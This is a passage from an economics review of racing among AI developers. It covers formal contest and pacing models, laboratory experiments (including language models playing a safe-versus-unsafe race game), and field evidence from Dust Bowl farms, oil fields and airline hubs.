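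The right-hand side of each equation is the minimum reduction in hazard for which a developer would accept another month of delay. With three developers, *r* at 0.25 percent and π at one-half, this minimum is 8.3 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of it, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest effect for 7.5. Under a common rule, the minimum is 0.25 percent, one thirty-third as high.

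| | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period, months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 percent | 69 | 6 percent |
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11 percent | 27.7 | 53 percent |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50 percent | 18 | 75 percent |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95 percent | 14.6 | 81 percent |

A fourth developer adds little to the risk only because the other three are already racing hard. With four developers, each puts everything except its safety share into research, so none can go any faster.

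A single developer would have no rivals to overtake and no other company's losses to ignore, so it would follow the same condition as the common rule. But moving up the table corresponds to developers leaving the industry. It doesn't quite correspond to a merger, because each developer in the model has the same computing power however many there are, whereas two merged companies would have twice as many chips as either had alone.

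### Splitting the gap

Racing developers face a 75 percent risk, compared with 6 percent under a common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. The share of this gap attributed to the contest effect depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes.

If the prize no longer depends on speed, the hurdle drops from 8.3 to 0.75 percent and the risk drops to 12 percent, so the contest effect explains 91 percent of the gap in risk. Its share is only 39 percent if Gan begins instead with the hazard externality. Making each developer count all the hazard its own project adds lowers the hurdle to 2.75 percent and the risk to 33 percent, and ending the contest then lowers the risk to 6 percent.

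The order matters because the two causes multiply. To a developer, a month's lead is worth 2.75 percent, of which 2.5 points come from better odds of winning. A developer that counted all of its hazard would therefore accept a month's delay only if it reduced that hazard by at least 2.75 percent, while one that counts only a third of it requires three times the reduction, or 8.3 percent.

Gan repeats the calculation for a lower level of danger, where racing leads to catastrophe 25 percent of the time. The entries in the table are percentages.

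| | High danger | Lower danger |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when developers race | 75 | 25 |
| Risk without the contest effect | 12 | 10 |
| Risk without the hazard externality | 33 | 8 |
| Risk under a common rule | 6 | 4 |
| Contest effect's part of the gap, taking it away first | 91 | 69 |
| Contest effect's part of the gap, taking it away last | 39 | 20 |
| Average of the two orders | 65 | 44 |

Averaged over both orders, the contest effect matters more than the hazard externality when the danger is high and slightly less when it is lower.

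These figures are illustrative and depend on how Gan set κ. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then gave κ the value that made this their best choice. The contest effect therefore includes any part of this choice that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. If company leaders were moving fast because they thought the danger was small, their speed would still be counted as part of the contest effect.

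That possibility is serious. When the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone make developers go at least that fast, even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. The 75 percent figure is a judgement about a very fast takeoff with little effort on safety, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. People who accept that figure have good reason to blame the contest, more than people who think the danger is much smaller.

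The common rule in the table is also extreme. It almost stops capability research and increases the time until arrival from 18 months to nearly six years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47 percent.

### More developers, more hazard

Gan's baseline keeps the industry's total hazard constant as developers enter, as long as their research shares stay the same. Three developers are then as dangerous as one that works at the same pace, and a newcomer affects the hazard only by changing incentives. This assumption helps isolate the effect of incentives, but it is hard to believe for separate companies, each of which could lose control of its own system.

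In a variant, every developer brings its own fixed amount of hazard. A newcomer adds danger directly, but developers no longer count a smaller fraction of their own hazard when it enters. Each developer's share of the prize still shrinks. Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each developer may slow down a little as the industry grows beyond three. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because more projects can go wrong.

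An observer who watched only one company could draw the wrong conclusion, because that company might become more careful after a rival entered even as the world became less safe.

Gan also considers forcing every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. This reduces the racing risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because developers respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent. If safety research becomes more productive instead, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

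This is the basis for Gan's assessment of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not change the racing hurdle. The audits could reduce risk by making companies spend more on safety, but the companies would gain as much as before from going faster. Gan does not model the audits, so the result doesn't show whether they would catch a dangerous system before its developer lost control of it.

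### Slowing down alone, or publishing everything

If one of three developers cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

When one developer slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. They now have a better chance of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But their race with each other is also closer to even, so a small lead changes their odds of winning by more. Gan finds that if *N* developers start level and one slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business a developer keeps whether or not it wins. With two developers, this condition always holds. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times as much. Restraint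 by one company is therefore more likely to spread in a concentrated industry.

According to the Harris School's more optimistic account, if one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Both results require the commitment to be believable, but a developer that promised to go slowly would gain by breaking its promise.

In Gan's model, publication works better than restraint. If every developer immediately publishes its findings about capabilities, all of them work from a shared frontier. No developer can get ahead, so both the race and the hazard externality end. In a race among three developers, one that speeds up gets aełull month's benefit and adds a third of the hazard. When the three share a frontier, the same extra research still adds a third of the hazard but brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third of a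 month. Each developer therefore weighs the danger against the delay exactly as the industry would, and the condition is again *V* = *r*.

Gan presents this as an ideal. A company that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, and one that holds back its best work still has the same reasons to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and people outside the industry who might use them to cause harm. Gan's model leaves out both groups, and the second omission seems at least as large a problem as the first.

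### A safety threshold that keeps moving

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once, but real companies can see a rival speed up and do the same. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed.

The model has two firms and a safety threshold, which represents what the world knows about controlling AI. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm advances. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below it. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, both risk losing everything. Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

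In a hypothetical example, a year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. The threshold rises at half the speed of racing, and the hazard above the threshold is constant.

- If both firms race instead of pacing, each advances half a year's worth further in a year. This adds 10 percent to its profits and costs it 5 percent because of the rival's progress, a net gain of 5 percent. When the hazard is below 5 percent a year, racing together is worth the risk, and the firms can't sustain pacing.
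- A leader whose rival will race whatever happens gains the full 10 percent by racing on. When the hazard is above 10 percent a year, even this leader does better to wait at the threshold for a while. Pacing is then an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, both outcomes are possible. The firms would both prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about simply by slowing down. It depends on whether the rival will pace too once it has caught up.

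When pacing holds, a leader at the threshold lets its rival catch up, and the two then advance together. They do this without a government or a contract, because each knows that pulling ahead would start a race both would regret. But if the leader is already far above the threshold, it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of racing speed, firms would give up less profit by pacing, and the two cut-offs in the example would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. Greater patience can also make pacing easier if the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold.

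Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays inside the company for a fixed time before the rival sees it. A firm can then race in secret and have a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. Secrecy doesn't affect whether firms pace if the hazard is too low to support pacing anyway, or high enough that pacing holds however long the delay. Between those levels, pacing holds only up to a maximum delay. With a discount rate of 15 percent a year, their formula gives the following limits on the delay for the example.

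| Hazard above the threshold, percent a year | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1.0 year |
| 6 | 2.1 years |
| 7 | 4.7 years |

Developers usually release models within months, so in this example secrecy would matter only when the hazard was barely high enough to support pacing. Other figures would give shorter limits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten or remove the delay.

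### Why the models disagree

Letting developers know more about each other is safer when they can respond to each other's actions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to take fewer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters both from doing so. Real developers face both situations, since they respond to each other every few months but may treat the last stage before a major breakthrough as their only chance. An evaluator could report that a company had broken an agreed limit without revealing how close its rivals were, which might provide most of the benefit of sharing information with less of the risk.

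Most models that vary the number of developers find that more developers means more risk, because all of these models assume a large reward for finishing first. In the release model of Choi and colleagues, competition can also make developers too slow, because each waits to learn from the other's release. In the racing models, a catastrophe at one company ruins the others too, so none survives to learn from it. Competition is therefore more likely to encourage caution about failures that the industry can survive and study than about a single irreversible one.

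The two models treat resources differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of chips among developers, so a merger concentrates the same chips in fewer hands. In Gan's model, a developer that leaves the race takes its chips with it. If the remaining developers instead bought those chips and used them to go faster, part of the benefit of having fewer developers could disappear.

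None of these models includes the losses of people outside the industry. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' own joint value, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about their profits. In the example with the moving threshold, the two firms would go on racing at a hazard of just under 5 percent a year, which amounts to a 39 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years. Continuing would be the right choice for their shareholders' profits, and a single merged company would also continue.

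## Laboratory experiments on group size, unequal stakes and racing

When a company leaves a real industry, the remaining companies' stakes, rivalries and dealings with one another tend to change at the same time. In a laboratory, an experimenter can add players to a game without changing what each gains from contributing, or raise one player's stake without changing the number of players, so any difference in behaviour has a known cause. However, the players are mostly students or online volunteers playing for small sums.

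### More players with the same return

In the standard public-goods experiment, each player receives some tokens every round. A token the player keeps earns one cent. A token put into a group account pays every member, including the contributor, the same amount, which is less than a cent. If that amount is 0.30 cents and the group has ten members, a player who gives up one cent creates three cents for the group and gets back 0.30. A player who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, although everyone would be better off if everyone gave everything.

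As with the sea wall, the effect of adding players depends on whether they split the existing benefit, so that each token returns less to its giver, or leave the return at 0.30 cents. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew, but that groups of ten gave at least as much as groups of four when the return stayed the same.

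To study groups larger than ten, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of up to 100. Each student had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Paying so many people in cash would have cost too much, so most students earned up to three points of course credit instead. These students made one decision every few days. At a return of 0.30 cents, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75 cents, group size made no discernible difference.

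This contradicts the claim that small groups always provide more. A likely reason is that large groups had much more to gain. The next table shows each member's gain per round, in experimental dollars before conversion into credit or cash, if everyone gives everything instead of nothing.

| Group size | Return of 0.30 cents | Return of 0.75 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 10 | $1.00 | $3.25 |
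| 40 | $5.50 | $14.50 |
| 100 | $14.50 | $37.00 |

A selfish player has no more reason to give in a group of 100 than in a group of four. But many people seem to care how much good their contribution does, or hope that others will join in when the possible gain is large. Even so, the large groups were far from full cooperation. In the last round, nearly 40 percent of members in two groups of 100 gave nothing, while 15 to 20 percent gave everything.

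Attendance may explain part of the difference. The software counted students who forgot to log in as giving nothing. In later rounds, missed log-ins accounted for up to 60 percent of decisions in groups of four with the low return, compared with 35 to 45 percent in groups of 100. Attendance can't explain all of the difference, because Isaac and colleagues ran three cash sessions in which 40 people played all ten rounds in one sitting, and those groups gave more than the groups playing for credit.

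Isaac and colleagues also tried a return of 0.03 cents in groups of 40. Each token was then worth 1.2 cents to the whole group, the same as in a group of four with a return of 0.30, so this treatment comes close to splitting one stake among ten times as many people. Groups of 40 gave less at this return than at 0.30, as the own-share rule predicts. However, in later experiments with up to 100 people and returns of a few hundredths, large groups could still contribute about as much as small groups with much higher returns.

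Later experiments found that pairs cooperated most when the return was high. For an industry with a few leading companies, this result is probably more relevant than the comparison between groups of 4 and 100.

### When one careless player is enough

Group size matters much more when the outcome depends on the member who makes the least effort. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7 to represent their effort. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone chose, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1.

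Nobody can gain by free riding here, because a player who expects everyone else to choose 7 does best by choosing 7 too. But choosing 7 is risky, because somebody else may choose a low number. If one other person chooses 1, a player who chose 7 earns only 10 cents.

If each of the other players will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays more on average than choosing 1 only when there is a better than even chance that all of them choose 7. In a pair, the partner only has to be more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 16, each of the 15 others must choose 7 with a probability of at least 95.5 percent, so a player can be fairly confident in every other member and still have good reason to choose 1.

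In the large groups, the lowest number chosen fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs who kept the same partner settled on 7. Pairs whose partners changed every round did so much less reliably, so part of the advantage of small groups seems to come from dealing with the same party repeatedly. The stakes per player were the same in large groups and pairs, so this is some of the best evidence that fewer parties can sustain more care even when each party's share stays the same.

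### One member with more at stake

Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, tested Olson's idea of a "privileged" group with 81 people in Amsterdam, who played in groups of three for ten rounds and received 20 tokens each per round. In ordinary groups, each token contributed paid every member half a token. In privileged groups, one randomly chosen member received 1.5 tokens instead, and so profited from contributing.

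Some groups could also punish. After seeing what everyone had given, a member could spend one token to take three away from another member.

| Average contribution per round, out of 60 tokens | Ordinary groups | Privileged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 12.6 | 26.0 |
| With punishment | 47.2 | 37.1 |

Without punishment, the privileged groups gave twice as much as ordinary groups. Nearly all the extra came from the favoured member, who gave 17 tokens on average. The other two gave 4.5 each, about the same as members of ordinary groups, so they free-rode no more than usual. Unlike Little Atlantis in the alliance example, they had no reason to cut back when the favoured member gave more, because each token they gave was worth the same however many the others had given.

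The favoured members could have earned more by giving all 20 tokens, but they tended to hold some back after the others had given little, apparently as a reprimand.

Punishment nearly quadrupled giving in ordinary groups but raised it by less than half in privileged ones. With only six groups of each kind, the resulting gap in total giving isn't statistically significant. But members with the same low stake gave significantly more in ordinary groups (15.7 tokens each) than in privileged groups (9.3).

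The payoffs may explain this. If the favoured member gives everything and the other two give nothing, all three end the round with 30 tokens. If the other two also give everything, they still end with 30 each, while the favoured member has 90. Because all the extra gain goes to the favoured member, the other two might reasonably see a punishment as pressure to work for somebody else. Reuben and Riedl found that low-stake members who had given nothing raised their contributions only about half as much after a punishment as their counterparts in ordinary groups. The favoured members also enforced contributions poorly, because their choice of whom to punish depended little on who had given least.

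An industry with one dominant company may face the same difficulty. That company might spend more on a shared precaution than any smaller rival, but if it collects most of the benefit, it may find it harder to get the others to spend too.

The favoured member's higher return was added without reducing anyone else's, so each contributed token produced 2.5 tokens of benefit in a privileged group and 1.5 in an ordinary one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that concentrating a fixed stake increases giving. A closer test of a merger would have taken the extra return from the other two members.

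### A race between two companies

None of these games has a prize for finishing first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired online volunteers who each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the rival chose.

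Choosing Unsafe raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback.

The next table shows a player's average earnings in points, calculated from these rules for a race that lasts nine rounds.

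| Choices | Maximum risk 10 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A player can take the whole prize from a careful rival by choosing Unsafe in just one round, which makes the contest effect very strong. If the rival does the same, the two are level again and both carry more risk. At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe do far worse than two who always choose Safe. In the 10 percent treatment, they do slightly better.

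The experiment was completed by 340 people. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher risks and found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent treatment after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and recruited a different mix of people for it. In the 10 percent treatment, 69 percent of participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. When the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments after the first round were no longer significant.

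The players had an own share of 1, meaning that their setbacks harmed only themselves, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time. This suggests that making AI developers pay for all the harm they cause might not be enough to stop them racing. But the volunteers risked only a couple of pounds, so their choices are weak evidence of how a board would act if it might lose its company, and no experiment can include the risk of a real catastrophe. The game also did not test how much care people would take to protect strangers, since no outsiders could be harmed.

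The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm's pace depends on the other's.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead. Fernández Domingos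 and Han did not plan these analyses in advance and warn against reading them as cause and effect. The experiment gives reason to expect companies to copy a rival's risk-taking, but much less reason to think that the company in last place is the most dangerous.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. The table shows the percentage of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

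| Player | Unsafe choices, percent |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 |
| People | 56 |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 |

Players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three and Claude Opus 5 used only two. Opus 5 also reacted to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe nearly always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was nearly useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's.

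They then ran 180 races with three, four or five companies. They used two models, and in each race copies of the same model played all the companies.

| Unsafe choices, percent | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84 | 87 | 84 |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies rose. But the payoffs changed too, so Pham and colleagues don't interpret their figures as an effect of group size. If everyone chose Safe, each company earned 1 point a round with two companies but lost 0.2 points a round with five. Isaac and colleagues had kept the return per token fixed to avoid this problem.

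The largest increase in Unsafe choices may have come from adding a third company. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 55 percent of the time in two-company races and 84 percent in three-company races. But the two sets of races were not matched, so the difference could have other causes.

In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was in the lead, which is consistent with the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. When the prompt described the company's executive as comfortable with risk, the model instead chose Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. Pham and colleagues think this happened because companies that often chose Unsafe had moved into the lead. The same problem affects the human results.

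The description of the executive affected the models' choices far more than the number of companies did. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, while going from three companies to four or five never moved the average by more than 11 points. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. In a detailed test, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. A model that loses track of who is ahead can still produce moves that look like a strategy, so these races are weak evidence about what companies would do.

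## Farms, oil fields and airlines: what large producers did

Farmers and airlines have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, but their sizes are not randomly assigned. A large farm may differ from a small one in wealth, soil and machinery, as well as in how much of the sand blown off its fields lands back on its own land. A field study has to account for these other differences before it can attribute a producer's behaviour to the share of the harm it bears itself.

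### How one farm's sand buried another's wheat

From 1930 to 1940, drought and wind stripped topsoil from the American Great Plains. Hansen and Libecap explain that the finest particles rose as dust and could cross several states. No farm was large enough to catch its own dust, which sometimes enriched the land where it settled. Heavier grains, which made up most of the moving soil, bounced or rolled along the ground and piled up in drifts as high as 40 feet, mostly on neighbouring fields. A large farm could catch many of these grains itself.

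Strips of stubble on fallow land, which was left unplanted for a season, held the soil. Stubble a foot high sheltered about 20 feet of very sandy ground downwind, or more than 300 feet of heavy clay. But sand from an unprotected farm upwind could bury the strips and make them useless, so a farmer had less reason to leave them if his neighbours left none.

To stop the erosion completely, farmers would have had to manage 50,000 to 500,000 acres or more as one unit. Agricultural economists of the time thought the right size for a wheat farm was about 1,280 acres, and larger farms gained little in efficiency. Most farms were much smaller than that because the Homestead Act had limited settlers' claims to between 160 and 320 acres. In 1935, two-thirds of the farms on the plains had fewer than 500 acres.

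### Farm size and fallow land

Soil conservation officials recommended leaving between a third and a half of cropland fallow. Farmers in North Dakota left less than that, according to a 1936 survey of 263 farms. Farms of 240 acres or less left 9 percent fallow. Farms of 241 to 880 acres left between 11 and 15 percent, with no upward trend within that range. All the groups above 880 acres left 18 percent or more, and farms of more than 2,050 acres left 22 percent.

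For a broader test, Hansen and Libecap used the agricultural censuses from 1930 to 1964. They took the counties where crops covered at least 40 percent of farmland, more than 200 in each census, and related the percentage of cropland left fallow to the average size of a farm. Their estimates for 1935 were:

| Average farm size, acres | Cropland left fallow, percent |
|---|---|
| 512 (the actual average) | 14 |
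| 758 | 24 |
| 1,526 | 36 |

The estimated increase stopped at 1,526 acres. A farm of that size was tiny compared with a whole erosion zone, but large enough that much of its heavy sand stayed within its boundaries.

Counties with large farms may have differed from other counties in ways the census didn't record, so Hansen and Libecap also looked at changes within each county as its farms grew. The relationship held but was weaker, with an extra 100 acres going with 1.7 percentage points more fallow, compared with about 4 points in the 1935 comparison between counties.

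Hansen and Libecap then asked whether fallow land reduced erosion. They compared government surveyors' 1934 maps of the damage with the percentage of each county's farmland under cultivation, allowing for rainfall, wind and sandy soil. A county that cultivated 51 percent of its farmland had a 16 percent chance of severe erosion. The chance rose to 26 percent at the average cultivation level of 66 percent, and to 58 percent if farmers cultivated all the land.

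This step is less convincing as evidence about farm size. Cultivation is measured from the 1930 census, when farmers in these counties left only about 5 percent of cropland fallow, so most of the difference in cultivation between counties must have come from how much land they used for crops instead of pasture. Hansen and Libecap have good evidence that cultivation made erosion worse, and separate evidence that small farms left less land fallow, but they don't report a direct comparison between farm size and erosion.

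### Poor farmers or careless neighbours?

Poverty could produce the same pattern. A family with 200 acres and a mortgage may have to plant every acre to get through the year, even if all the sand from its fields would land on its own crops. Hansen and Libecap acknowledge that farmers with very small farms and mortgages or rent to pay may have been unable to afford to leave land fallow. Officials in the 1930s similarly complained that many farms were too small to both conserve the soil and support a family.

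In 1935 and 1940, counties with a wider range of farm sizes had less fallow, which is easier to explain by harm between neighbours than by poverty. In 1935, the fallow percentage was 2.6 points lower for every extra 100 acres in the standard deviation of farm size, a measure of how widely sizes varied. Suppose one county has two farms of 500 acres, and another has one of 900 and one of 100. The average size is the same, but in the second county 90 percent of the land belongs to the large farm. If only a farmer's own acreage and wealth mattered, the second county should have more fallow. It could have less if careless small farms discouraged their larger neighbours from fallowing.

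Some of the largest farms were probably cattle ranches. In a county that mixed ranches with small wheat farms, the small farms would hold most of the cropland, and the county would have little fallow even if no sand blew across farm boundaries. Hansen and Libecap left out counties that were mainly pasture, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

It is fairly clear that small farms on the plains protected their soil less than large ones did. It is harder to say how much of the difference arose because neighbours bore the damage and how much because small farmers were poor. Merging farms would help in either case, but a loan would help only a farmer who wanted to leave land fallow and couldn't afford to.

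### Soil conservation districts

The government first tried to persuade farmers. From 1934, the federal Soil Conservation Service set up 79 demonstration areas to show them what strips of fallow could do, but few took part. In the areas with surviving records, cooperating farmers had 25 percent of their cultivated land in fallow or protective strips, compared with 14 percent for non-cooperating farmers. At Dalhart in the Texas Panhandle, cooperating farms averaged 629 acres and non-cooperating farms averaged 418.

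In 1937 President Roosevelt sent the states a model law for soil conservation districts. The districts covered whole erosion zones, and some in Kansas had nearly 600,000 acres. A land-use rule bound every farmer in a district if a majority voted for it. If a farmer did not stop his soil from blowing away, officials could enter his land, do the work themselves and charge him the cost plus 5 percent. Farmers who complied got equipment, seed and loans, and those whose fields endangered their neighbours could lose federal payments worth about $162 a year.

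Hansen and Libecap expected large farmers to be the main supporters of the districts, because sand from other people's land did them the most damage. They found the names of petitioners for three Montana districts formed between 1942 and 1953. In one, the petitioners' farms averaged 2,889 acres, nearly twice the county average. In the other two, they were only 17 and 4 percent larger than average, so this evidence is weak.

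The drought of the 1950s was at least as severe as that of the 1930s, but the wind did much less damage, and it did less in the 1970s too. Hansen and Libecap credit larger farms and the new districts. The average farm in their crop-growing counties grew from 512 acres in 1935 to 778 in 1954. The fallow percentage rose only from 14 to 17, though the census had also stopped counting idle land as fallow. Such a small rise seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Better-placed strips, stubble left on cultivated ground, or land returned to grass could have helped without appearing in the fallow figures.

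Farm size and the districts changed at the same time, so the recovery doesn't show how much each contributed. It also leaves the question about poverty open, because the districts gave small farmers money as well as rules. It does show that farmers could control the damage without anyone owning a 50,000-acre farm. A common rule covered the erosion zone, while farms stayed small enough to run efficiently.

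### One oil reservoir, many owners

Hansen and Libecap compare the soil districts to unitization in the oil industry. Several companies may own land above the same reservoir, and American law traditionally gave the oil to whoever pumped it out. A company that pumps slowly loses oil to its neighbours' wells. Each company therefore drills too many wells and pumps too fast, which lowers the pressure and leaves oil in the ground. Under unitization, one company operates the whole field and the owners divide the profits.

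Companies that shared an oil field often failed to agree to run it as a single unit, even though all of them could gain. Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil Field Unitization*, traced the failures to imperfect information. The owners must agree on each one's share of the profits, which depends on how much oil lies under each piece of land. Each company knows more about its own wells than its neighbours do, and has a reason to claim that its land is the best. Agreement should be easier before anyone has drilled, because no owner yet knows that it has the richest part of the field.

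Agreement is harder with more owners, even if each is reasonable. Suppose each owner has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposed division, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 90 percent with two owners but only 36 percent with twenty. Going ahead without those who refuse is risky because they can keep pumping and draw off oil that the others have left in the ground.

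Oil fields are therefore mainly evidence about how easily owners can agree. A company with a fifth of the reservoir bears more of the waste than one with a twentieth, but holding back alone may do it little good while its neighbours can take the oil. The comparison still isn't perfectly clean, because with fewer owners, each also has more to gain from a deal and can better afford the engineers and lawyers needed to negotiate it.

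### Why an airline delays its own flights

When an airline adds a flight at a crowded airport, it delays other planes, including some of its own. Jan Brueckner argued in 2002 that an airline with most of an airport's flights would take most of this delay into account. Concentrated airports should therefore have shorter delays.

At first sight, delays seem worse where one airline dominates. Atlanta, Detroit, Newark and Philadelphia each had one dominant airline and some of the worst delays in the United States. In *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays* (2003), Mayer and Sinai attribute these delays to airlines' use of hubs, the airports where their passengers change planes. If an airline already connects its hub to 50 cities, adding one more lets it sell tickets between the new city and each of the other 50. One new round trip therefore creates 100 connecting routes,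 counting both directions.

Passengers will only buy connecting tickets if they don't have to wait long between flights. A hub airline therefore schedules its arrivals close together, and then its departures, in clusters called banks. The planes have to queue for the runway, but the airline accepts this to keep connections short. Other airlines at the same airport have no connecting passengers there, so they can spread their flights through the day.

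Mayer and Sinai tested this with records of 66 million flights between 1988 and 2000, using the ten million Friday flights for most of their estimates. They measured delay as the extra time each flight took compared with the fastest flight on the same route that month. Delays averaged 30 minutes. At the largest hubs, the hub airline's departing flights were delayed 5.6 minutes more than other airlines' flights from the same airport, and its arriving flights 2.8 minutes more.

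The hub airline suffers most of the delay created by its banks, the clusters of flights it schedules close together so that passengers can connect. It has taken that delay into account and decided that the connections are worth it. Long delays at a dominated airport therefore aren't evidence that the airline ignores the harm it does. To find out whether concentration reduces congestion, a researcher has to compare airports with similar amounts of hub traffic.

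Mayer and Sinai found that concentration reduced flight delays, but not by much. They estimated the effect of an airport going from average concentration (an index of 0.40) to a single airline (an index of 1). When they compared different airports, delays were about 4 minutes shorter per flight. When they followed the same airports over time, the reduction was only 1.0 to 1.6 minutes, or about 2 minutes when they excluded four airports where the government already limited the number of flights.

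### How the measure of delay changes the answer

Rupp (2009) repeated the test, measuring delay against the published timetable, and found no sign that airlines internalise congestion. The next table uses invented figures to show how two measures of the same flights can give different results.

| Minutes | Airport with many airlines | Airport with one dominant airline |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible flight | 100 | 100 |
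| Actual flight | 130 | 125 |
| Flight time in the timetable | 125 | 115 |
| Delay against the fastest flight | 30 | 25 |
| Delay against the timetable | 5 | 10 |

Flights from the dominated airport take less time but arrive later than scheduled, because the airline allowed less time for them. An airline can also improve its punctuality without flying faster, by publishing longer flight times. Airlines do this, but not enough to offset the delays. Mayer and Sinai found that published flight times rose only about two-thirds as much as actual ones between 1988 and 2000.

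Delay against the timetable matters to passengers who need to arrive on time. But time lost compared with the fastest flight seems a better test of whether airlines take congestion into account, because it doesn't depend on how cautiously an airline writes its timetable. The choice of measure may not explain the whole disagreement. Ater (2010), in *Internalization of Congestion at U.S. Hub Airports*, points out that Rupp also controlled for more of the other influences on delay.

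The dispute is about the effect of concentration, but both measures show that hub airlines delay their own flights. In the 2002 working paper of the same title, Mayer and Sinai report that a hub airline's flights from its own hub were up to 6.7 percentage points less likely to arrive within 15 minutes of schedule than comparable flights by other airlines.

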